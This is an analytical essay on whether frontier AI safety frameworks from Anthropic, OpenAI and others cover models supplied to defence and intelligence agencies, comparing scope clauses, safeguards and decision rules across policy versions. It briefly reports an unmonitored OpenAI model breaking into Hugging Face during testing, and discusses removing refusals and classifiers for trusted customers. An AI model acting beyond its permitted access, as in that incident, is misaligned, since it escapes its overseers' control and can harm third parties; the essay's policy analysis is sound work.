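# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks apply to government and national-security deployments

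## Safety frameworks and government customers

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it puts in place when it finds them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks mainly address catastrophic harm, most often from biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that automates AI development. Anthropic and its competitors address other harms in separate usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with their models.

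Several of these developers also supply defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since that September) chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national-security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). The recurring threat in the frameworks is a private individual or small group getting help from a model. It is not obvious that the same rules apply to an air force or a signals intelligence agency.

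Whether safety frameworks cover government deployments matters because companies and legislators commonly point to the frameworks as the main check on catastrophic risk from AI. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that they have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. States are also among the most powerful users a model can have. An agency has money, trained staff, secret data and legal authority to do things that would be crimes for anyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in national-security agencies. Excluding government deployments would leave some of the most consequential uses of AI without this check, but if the frameworks do cover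 them, developers have made promises that a secretive customer may be able to keep them from fulfilling.

### How an if-then rule works

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained the logic that safety frameworks share in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or even development until it does. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who never expect it can both accept a rule that requires little beyond testing until a model has the capability.

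The rules for biological weapons, for example, start from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold is similar. A model reaches it when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Both definitions depend on how much the model can help a certain kind of person, and they stay the same whoever buys the model.

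Then comes the test. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs a laboratory and the model, and see whether they could produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that, so developers approximate it. Karnofsky describes several substitutes:

- Volunteers attempt the hard laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI over a chat channel, which shows where advice helps most.
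- The model answers questions on chemistry and biology that are easier than the real task.

The question sets are the cheapest of these to run, and in 2024 they were also the most common. A model that fails them is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, but passing does not establish that it could replace one. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold, though this still requires judgement. Anthropic held its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 against the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

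At the lower threshold, the rule commits Anthropic to maintaining safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections, a name modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. Anthropic lists the main safeguards against misuse in a Risk Report, an assessment of catastrophic risk that its policy has required every three to six months since February 2026. Classifiers, which are separate models, scan requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Other monitoring reviews the traffic afterwards. Access controls exempt some vetted users from the classifiers, and a bounty programme pays outsiders who find ways round them. Anthropic also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can retrain the model not to refuse requests.

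Safeguards can visibly limit what ordinary users can do with a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that sends requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, Opus 5. The company concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. A government laboratory working on biodefence might therefore ask Anthropic to remove the restriction.

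Anthropic has loosened its rule on when it can deploy a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. Under the current version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They need explicit approval from the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, kept the stricter rule that a model at the High level cannot be deployed until safeguards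 sufficiently minimise the risk.

A developer can still delay a model's release without a binding promise to do so. On 30 November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had postponed a release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

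### How agencies obtain models

The simplest route is an account on the ordinary commercial service, with the same safeguards that any firm would get. This can be much more useful than what officials have at work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one US official described paying privately for Claude and finishing in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

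A government cloud is a hosting environment that meets the government's own security rules. The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level, and its GenAI.mil platform runs at Level 5, the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Google's Gemini for Government became the platform's first product in December 2025. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, joined it at the end of August 2026. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

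The classified networks are a level above that. They hold secret information and are not connected to the public internet. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 means secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply both levels "for lawful operational use": OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Some of the eight are known mainly for providing chips or hosting rather than for building models. A model can also arrive inside another firm's software, as Claude did in the contractor Palantir's Maven toolkit. Anthropic is not on the list because of a dispute over contract terms,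 and by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

Finally, a developer can build a custom version. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company to do this for national-security customers; its product is Claude Gov. An agency may run a standard model on a classified network, and a developer could in principle put a custom one on an unclassified cloud, so the type of network does not show which model is in use or what the developer changed.

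### Four questions in one

Whether a framework "applies" to one of these deployments is too broad a question, and is better split into four: whether the developer has tested the model, whether the safeguards its abilities require are working in this deployment, who decides that the deployment goes ahead, and whether the public learns any of this. A favorable answer to one does not guarantee a favorable answer to the next.

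Safeguards are applied separately to each route by which people reach a model, so testing the model does not show whether they are running on a given route. An example that did not involve a government is Anthropic's use of classifiers to block biological-weapons content, which it first released with its models in May 2025. From then until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A government cloud or a classified network is another such route.

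Test results for a public model also do not fully apply to a custom version, though they give the developer a good deal of information about it. Karnofsky warns that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it after different fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) or with access to more tools.

A company decides whether to supply a model, and the customer decides how to use it. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework. The Pentagon's position is that it must be free to use what it buys for all lawful purposes, and even Amodei accepted during the dispute that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. The main question for a safety framework is whether the customer's control over use includes the power to turn safeguards off.

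Public reporting is the weakest of the four, at least for classified work. Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact its Risk Reports to comply with national-security restrictions or contracts, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warren, addressed how little the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools. It also matters whether a written rule requires a step, whether the developer reports having taken it, and whether an outsider can check. The figures on the contractor traffic came from Anthropic's own report, and without that disclosure an outsider could not have learned of the gap from the published framework.

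### Three test cases

Three hypothetical deployments, each further from an ordinary public release than the one before, bring out the differences.

In Case A, an agency buys a standard model through a government cloud. The products on GenAI.mil come close, although the Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", so it may not be entirely standard. Testing poses little difficulty because the developer has already examined the same model for its public release. It is unclear whether the classifiers and monitoring also run in the government's environment, and who reads the alerts if they do.

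In Case B, a developer trains a version of a model to refuse less and supplies it only on a classified network. Claude Gov is the nearest known example. Refusals are a safeguard, so the developer has deliberately weakened one layer of protection. The modified version may need new tests, and it is unclear who can monitor its use on a classified network. There is also no public release to prompt the developer to publish the usual documents.

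In Case C, a developer gives an intelligence agency a model that is above a danger threshold and has never been publicly released, with the cyber or biology safeguards off. Parts of this have already happened. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A month earlier, Breaking Defense mentioned that the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, was reportedly using an earlier Mythos model that was not yet public. That report is second-hand and doesn't specify which safeguards were on, so it makes Case C plausible but doesn't document an instance of it.

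In Case C, it matters which kind of safeguard is removed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both included cyberattack capabilities in their frameworks when METR compared them in December 2025. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research, but none for cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations. An agency's request for a model without its hacking safeguards would therefore involve a capability with a named threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not at Anthropic.

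## Which models and deployments Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy neither exempts government customers nor expressly includes them, so whether it covers them depends on general wording, which the company changed in February 2026. Before the change, the main duties applied to every model Anthropic had. The duty to publish a risk assessment now applies only to "publicly deployed" models and to some internal ones. A model that Anthropic supplies only to an intelligence agency does not clearly fit either group.

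### Version 2.2: all models, all customers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 14 May 2025 until 24 February 2026, required every model to meet at least the ASL-2 Standard. Anthropic had to train its models to refuse to help cause harm, monitor automatically for misuse, enforce a usage policy against catastrophic uses, and protect model weights from opportunistic thieves. The deployment measures covered both employees and external users, and Anthropic defined the latter as "our users and customers". A defence agency that buys Claude is a customer, whether it buys the standard product or a custom one.

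Anthropic first made a quick assessment of whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model met that standard if its gain on automated tests in dangerous fields equaled what four times as much "effective compute" would bring. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A model also met the standard if it had six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. If neither condition applied, Anthropic did not have to test the model further unless the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted more testing.

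A government version made by training a public model for a few more weeks might well have met neither trigger. But the full tests of the public model would already have measured what it could do once it stopped refusing. In those tests Anthropic had to assume that attackers could get round the safeguards, so it tested models without their safety training and fine-tuned them to refuse as little as possible. The tests would not have measured anything the model learned afterwards, for instance from an agency's secret data on pathogens or software flaws.

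The stricter ASL-3 Standard applied once a model reached the lower biological threshold or Anthropic could not rule out that it had. One criterion allowed trusted users to have a version with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Another required Anthropic to document how all relevant models would meet the criteria, even in third-party environments with different safeguards, and the same requirement applied to the security of the weights. A government cloud run by another company is a third-party environment, so Anthropic could not leave safeguards there to the host. However, the documentation would have gone into internal reports, and the company promised to publish only summaries of them.

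The kind of deployment did affect publication. Anthropic promised to release those summaries when it deployed a model, but added in a footnote that for "limited deployments" it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity". The test results for a government-only model would therefore probably have gone to officials, perhaps from the same government that was buying it. Version 2.2 thus distinguished between public and other deployments before version 3 did, but the distinction affected only who saw the results, and Anthropic still had to assess and protect the model.

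### How the wording changed in version 3

Version 3 replaced the earlier reports with Risk Reports, and the new scope clause came in with them. The five versions so far differ as follows:

- **3.0 (24 February 2026).** Anthropic promised that each Risk Report would cover all publicly deployed models. It would also cover internally deployed models that the company judged could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. A footnote tied "significant risks" to all the capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons.
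- **3.1 (2 April).** The clause on public models stayed the same. For internal models, Anthropic changed the comparison, from its public models to the models in a prior Risk Report.
- **3.2 (29 April).** The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.
- **3.3 (26 May).** Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons and its rules on "off-cycle updates", the analyses of single models that it publishes between Risk Reports.
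- **3.4 (8 July).** Each report now describes the position on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promised to disclose that each redaction exists.

The phrase "publicly deployed" therefore dates from version 3.0, and Anthropic has kept it since. The scope for internal models has narrowed. Under version 3.4, an internal model is in scope only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Biological and chemical risks no longer count. No changelog entry describes this narrowing; the closest is the version 3.3 entry on off-cycle updates. If Anthropic had an unreleased model far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens but no better at AI research, it would have had to report on the model in March 2026 but would not have to now.

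Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as the current text (Anthropic, 2026). More changes are likely, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", such as working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

There is little sign that Anthropic chose the phrase to exclude governments. Its stated reason for the rewrite was competition between developers. Williams and Freund welcomed the coverage of internal models because a model can be dangerous before its release, and they knew of no other frontier company that reported on such models in a structured way. The drafters seem to have had public release and internal use in mind, and the clause does not mention supplying a model to a single outside customer.

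### Whether a government-only model counts as public

Anthropic defines neither "publicly deployed" nor "internally deployed" in version 3.4 of its policy. In ordinary English, a model that runs only on a classified network is not publicly deployed. It isn't internally deployed either if "internal" still means what it did in version 2.2, where internal users were Anthropic's employees. The policy could still cover an agency's version if Anthropic's own staff also used it and it posed enough risk from misalignment or automated research.

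The sentence after the scope clause supports the same reading. Anthropic may voluntarily include other models in a Risk Report, but "such inclusion does not expand the commitments below". The company could therefore discuss a government model in one report and omit it from the next without breaking its policy. This is only weak support, because the sentence would be needed even if every government model were in scope. Internal models below the bar are also outside the clause, and Anthropic may want to discuss those.

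The broader reading has some support. Since version 3.4, the clause's first sentence has stated that a Risk Report covers the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions" on the coverage date, and supplying a model to an air force is an action. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic (2026) also said on its website that the new reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", without mentioning public release. Both statements are evidence of what the company wanted the reports to be. However, the sentence on actions introduces a more specific list of models, and both lawyers and ordinary readers would normally give the list priority. The one-line website summary is weaker evidence still.

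A better argument comes from the threshold for misaligned AI systems. Anthropic writes there that the danger is most likely to arise first inside AI companies but may "down the line" apply to systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings". The company therefore expected the policy to deal with government deployments at some point. If a government-only model could never be in scope, Anthropic would have named a risk that it had no duty to examine in its own reports. This reads more like an oversight in the scope clause than a decision, but the duty is equally narrow either way.

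Anthropic reserves the right to redact its reports for national-security or contractual reasons, which supports either reading. It could need this right because the reports may cover national-security work, or because even a report on an ordinary public model may contain information the government wants kept secret, such as test results on nuclear or biological topics. Even if a government-only model is in scope, the same right could let Anthropic remove most of what it had written about that model.

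Outside readers learn more from a redaction than from an omission, because Anthropic must disclose each redaction. If a model is outside the policy's scope, there is no redaction to disclose. Anthropic must also commission an external review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. The reviewer sees nearly everything, except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent the company from sharing, and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the review covers only the report, so it doesn't extend to a government model that Anthropic has left out.

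### What Anthropic has done with unreleased models

Anthropic has published risk analyses of models that the public could not use. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covered Claude Mythos Preview when no Mythos model was on general release. In August the company wrote about Model 2, which it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using Model 2 "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding and other work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

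These precedents suggest that Anthropic is willing to report on models before they are public, but they don't do much to clarify the policy's wording. Anthropic was using Model 2 internally, and a jump on a test of automated research is the kind of change that brings an internal model into scope. Mythos Preview may have qualified for a similar reason, since version 3.1 already required an analysis within 30 days of the company finding that an internal model was in scope. Neither case shows that Anthropic regards supplying a model to selected outsiders as public deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, which suggests that the company thought the scope clause needed explaining.

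Whether Mythos 5 is publicly deployed depends on what counts as one model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it has the same weights as Fable 5, its public counterpart with more safeguards. Mythos 5 is therefore publicly deployed under another name if a model is just a set of weights, but not if a model includes its safeguards. The first definition seems closer to how Anthropic writes, since it treats safeguards as something it adds to a model. Under that definition, an agency that gets the public weights with the filters off is using an in-scope model, while an agency that gets even slightly retrained weights is using a new one. Anthropic does expect to analyse similar models together, which would make it easy to discuss a retrained government version alongside its public parent, but this only affects how a report is organised and does not add models to it.

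On balance, the narrow reading is better, so version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to cover a government-only model in its Risk Reports unless the model is also in scope because of how the company uses it internally. Anthropic could settle the question with one sentence. It has clarified the policy before, issuing version 3.1 partly because readers had pointed out unclear language on automated research, but none of the four updates since February defines "publicly deployed".

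### Which promises bind

The whole policy is voluntary, so a promise "binds" here only in the sense that Anthropic has made it without conditions about what other companies do. Version 3.4 has a table of thresholds, with Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in the next. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do, but says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations, which describe what would keep risk low if every frontier developer adopted them.

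For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from what it recommends to developers generally. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to stop state-level thieves. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to require that level of security for its own future models and now only recommends it. An appendix makes some of the recommendations firmer in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead, but none of those situations depends on who the customer is.

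Some of Anthropic's plans are firmer than others. It commits to publishing Risk Reports, keeping up the governance measures and maintaining the ASL-3 protections, though it may change the details of those protections. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals that the company grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties held between April and September. The work could help protect a government deployment that uses the same classifiers, but the goal did not require Anthropic to use them there.

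The ASL-3 promise is the strongest point in favour of the policy covering government and national-security deployments. Anthropic promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections if a model reaches the lower biological threshold. The row for that threshold does not contain the words "publicly deployed" or otherwise limit the promise to models on general sale. The phrase "publicly deployed" therefore restricts reporting more clearly than it restricts safeguards.

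There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, the protections include exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, and an agency could be one. Second, Anthropic says in a footnote that the column of plans adds no new commitments and only summarizes those in the rest of the policy and related documents. Much of the detail is in the Risk Reports. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. For a government model that no report describes, an outsider has only the general promise in the table.

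### Contract review

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to review major contracts covers a Pentagon contract regardless of what counts as public, and neither version exempts secret contracts. Version 2.2 explained major contracts with "i.e., deployment partnerships". Anthropic changed "i.e." to "e.g." from version 3.0, which widened the duty slightly by making partnerships only an example.

The review can enforce only the duties that the rest of the policy imposes. If a contract required Anthropic to remove the biological safeguards without other controls in their place, the officer would have good grounds to object, because the company has promised to maintain them. The officer could reasonably approve a contract that only barred Anthropic from publishing anything about a custom model, because on the narrow reading no Risk Report has to cover that model, and on the broad reading Anthropic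 may redact the report to honour a contract.

The officer also decides what those duties are. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and would try to clarify the text in the next update. Version 3.4 still gives the officer "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". So the person who approves a government contract may also decide whether the model involved counts as publicly deployed.

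Outsiders have few ways to check contract reviews, because Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the results or name the contracts. About once a year it commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, which might include contract review. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. Both are checks on a company that ignores its own rules, but they are less useful where the rules are unclear and the officer has chosen a permissible reading.

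### The three cases under both versions

The table shows what each version requires of Anthropic in the three test cases. It assumes that the model in Case A has reached the lower biological threshold, so the ASL-3 rules apply.

| Case | 2.2: safeguards | 2.2: publication | 3.4: safeguards | 3.4: Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Standard model, government cloud | Required, including in a partner's environment | Public summaries | Required, but no clause on partners' environments | Required |
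| B. Retrained model, classified network | Required, or equivalent controls for trusted users | Probably to a US government body instead | Probably required, with exemptions for trusted users | Probably not required |
| C. Unreleased model above a threshold, safeguards off | Equivalent controls for biology; no fixed rule for cyber | Probably to a US government body instead | As in B for biology; no threshold for cyber | Required only if Anthropic's internal use brings the model into scope |

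The policy's testing and reporting requirements are easy to apply to Case A. Its coverage of safeguards is weaker on the government cloud, because version 3.4 has no equivalent of the old clause on third-party environments. Anthropic must describe the safeguards on each in-scope model and discuss how well they work, which would be hard to do honestly if a government platform with many users had none of the classifiers. But the company no longer has to document that the safeguards are in place on each deployment route. It did disclose the unfiltered contractor traffic, which suggests that it thinks its duty to report on safeguards extends beyond its main product.

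The outcome in Case B changed most. Under version 2.2, a model retrained for an agency was clearly one of Anthropic's models and the agency was a customer. Anthropic had to apply either its normal protections or equally strong controls, and it expected to share its test results with some part of the government. Under version 3.4, the promise to protect the model probably still applies, but the text no longer includes the expectation that officials would receive the results. Neither the public nor an external reviewer has a right to a report. Anthropic may still share results with the government under a contract or another arrangement, but the policy doesn't require it.

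In Case C, the answer depends on the capability. For biology, version 2.2 required equivalent controls before Anthropic could remove the safeguards. There was never a fixed rule for hacking. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation, promised to test for it before or after deployment, and said it would consider giving users different levels of access. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold, so removing hacking safeguards for an intelligence agency does not by itself conflict with the policy.

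Case C is nevertheless more likely than Case B to be covered in a Risk Report. A developer's engineers most want to use its strongest unreleased model, as they did with Model 2. The model is in scope if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if its risks from misalignment or automated research are much greater than those in earlier reports. The report must then describe the model's deployment safeguards, and that description would include the agency's access, subject to redaction. A modest retrained model that only an agency uses would not come into scope in either of these ways, even if it refuses far fewer requests than the public version.

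## What the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others cover

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their main duties to deploying a model outside the company. This is broader than "publicly deployed", the phrase that limits Anthropic's Risk Reports, because supplying a model to only one intelligence agency is still an external deployment. Neither company exempts government customers, but both can treat a trusted customer or a small private release as less risky, and so require fewer safeguards or less testing. A framework can therefore cover a model that an agency runs with its safeguards off.

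### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The aim is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

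In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target.

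Under OpenAI's framework, High-capability models need sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical-capability models also need these safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the models. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical-capability model would need, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

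OpenAI reached that point in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a then unreleased model. OpenAI added security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet them. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

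On 18 August, between those two announcements, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The September announcement still applied the Critical threshold from version 2 (April 2025). A new version could change the scope rules as well as the thresholds.

### Which deployments OpenAI covers

Under version 2, the framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document. In it OpenAI lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the measures against each of them, and the evidence that those measures work. OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

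- every frontier model that the company plans "to deploy externally"
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- a minor update or a smaller, distilled model that turns out to be much more capable than expected

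The general rule and the examples don't depend on who the customer is. OpenAI doesn't define "externally", but it would be odd to describe a model running for the National Security Agency as internal to OpenAI.

In Case A, where an agency buys a standard model through a government cloud, the existing Safeguards Report may be enough, because OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments. But if the government's environment lacks the usual monitoring, the report relies on a protection that isn't there. This seems to be a change in deployment conditions that calls for a new assessment, although OpenAI's examples of such changes are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features.

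Case B is clearer because OpenAI would be supplying a version it had trained to refuse less, so a report that relied on refusals would no longer describe the deployment. However, OpenAI says in a footnote that a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have significantly increased. A government version of an older or weaker model could therefore get little attention. The footnote is harder to apply to a recent flagship, because OpenAI had already assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, as High in cybersecurity.

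OpenAI should also learn a good deal from its tests about how a model that refuses less would behave. It evaluates a version that hardly ever refuses on the relevant tests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the results as a lower bound on what people might later achieve. An agency with its own tools and secret data might go well beyond that bound.

The scope rule's main weakness is that it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of what a model might be able to do. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model that the company was not monitoring broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This monitoring failure doesn't show that OpenAI had left the model out of its framework. But a similar mistake about a custom government model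 could keep that model out of scope, and few people outside the agency would be able to notice.

### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

OpenAI accepts three main arguments that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a High model. The first is that the model reliably refuses and resists attempts to get around its refusals. The second is that monitoring would catch misuse before it did too much damage. The third is "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that creates the risk. OpenAI says trusted customer relationships, identity checks and special usage policies could support this third argument.

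The trust argument allows a deployment to be covered without the usual safeguards. A defence laboratory has a known identity, vetted staff and a contract with the company. OpenAI also judges trust against its own threat model, and for High biological capability the threat is terrorism by "non-state actors". The company could plausibly conclude that it had sufficiently minimised this risk even if it let the laboratory use a model without biological refusals.

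The argument is less convincing at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's concern there is "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems", a description that is not limited to non-state actors. An intelligence agency might want the model for this kind of hacking. OpenAI could still argue that a lawful agency would use it responsibly, but that argument would depend on the agency's intentions and competence, because the agency clearly fits the description.

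Trusting the customer also does little to reduce the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own. OpenAI requires separate arguments that address this risk, such as evidence that the model follows instructions or that human and AI overseers can stop it. These arguments should be as necessary for a military agent as for a commercial one, and possibly more so if the military gives the agent access to more dangerous systems.

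### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company, reviews each deployment that the framework covers. It receives a Capabilities Report on the test results and a Safeguards Report on the protections. If it is confident in the protections, it can recommend deployment. It can also ask for more evidence, or reject the protections and propose better ones or narrower conditions of use. The group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

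OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives non-binding advice on deployment. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI lets leadership decide without the group's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

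If the Pentagon wanted a model rated High without its cyber refusals, and the advisory group thought the remaining safeguards were too weak, OpenAI's leadership could still approve the contract without breaking the decision-making procedure. The framework would still require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but leadership decides whether they do. The group's main power would be to put its objections on record, since OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning.

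Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Those limits could easily apply to classified work. Employees can also report suspected violations, but these would be harder to spot in a deployment whose details they may not see.

OpenAI promises public disclosure only for "major deployments", a phrase it doesn't define. A chatbot for more than a million military staff would seem to qualify, but a custom model for one intelligence unit might not, even if it were more dangerous. OpenAI can also redact or summarise the findings it publishes, for reasons such as safety or intellectual property. National security isn't among its examples, but the list is open-ended. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would publish its findings "with each frontier model release", which leaves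 unclear what it would do when there is no release.

### OpenAI's separate legal framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. It covers models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", where the internal cases concern models that might circumvent oversight. Neither framework has an exception for models supplied to governments, though the newer one's coverage also depends on how the two laws define a model and what they exclude.

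The newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI also promises to record its assessment of each covered model in a report. For models under the EU Act, it promises to update that report if changes, such as further training that materially alters the model's capabilities, seriously undermine the case for accepting the risk.

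OpenAI lists manipulation, including influence operations, as a risk in this document, after moving persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A military or intelligence agency might want a model for such operations. OpenAI thinks measures such as monitoring after deployment often address this risk better than testing a model beforehand. That approach requires OpenAI to see how the customer uses the model.

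### From general availability to external deployment at Google DeepMind

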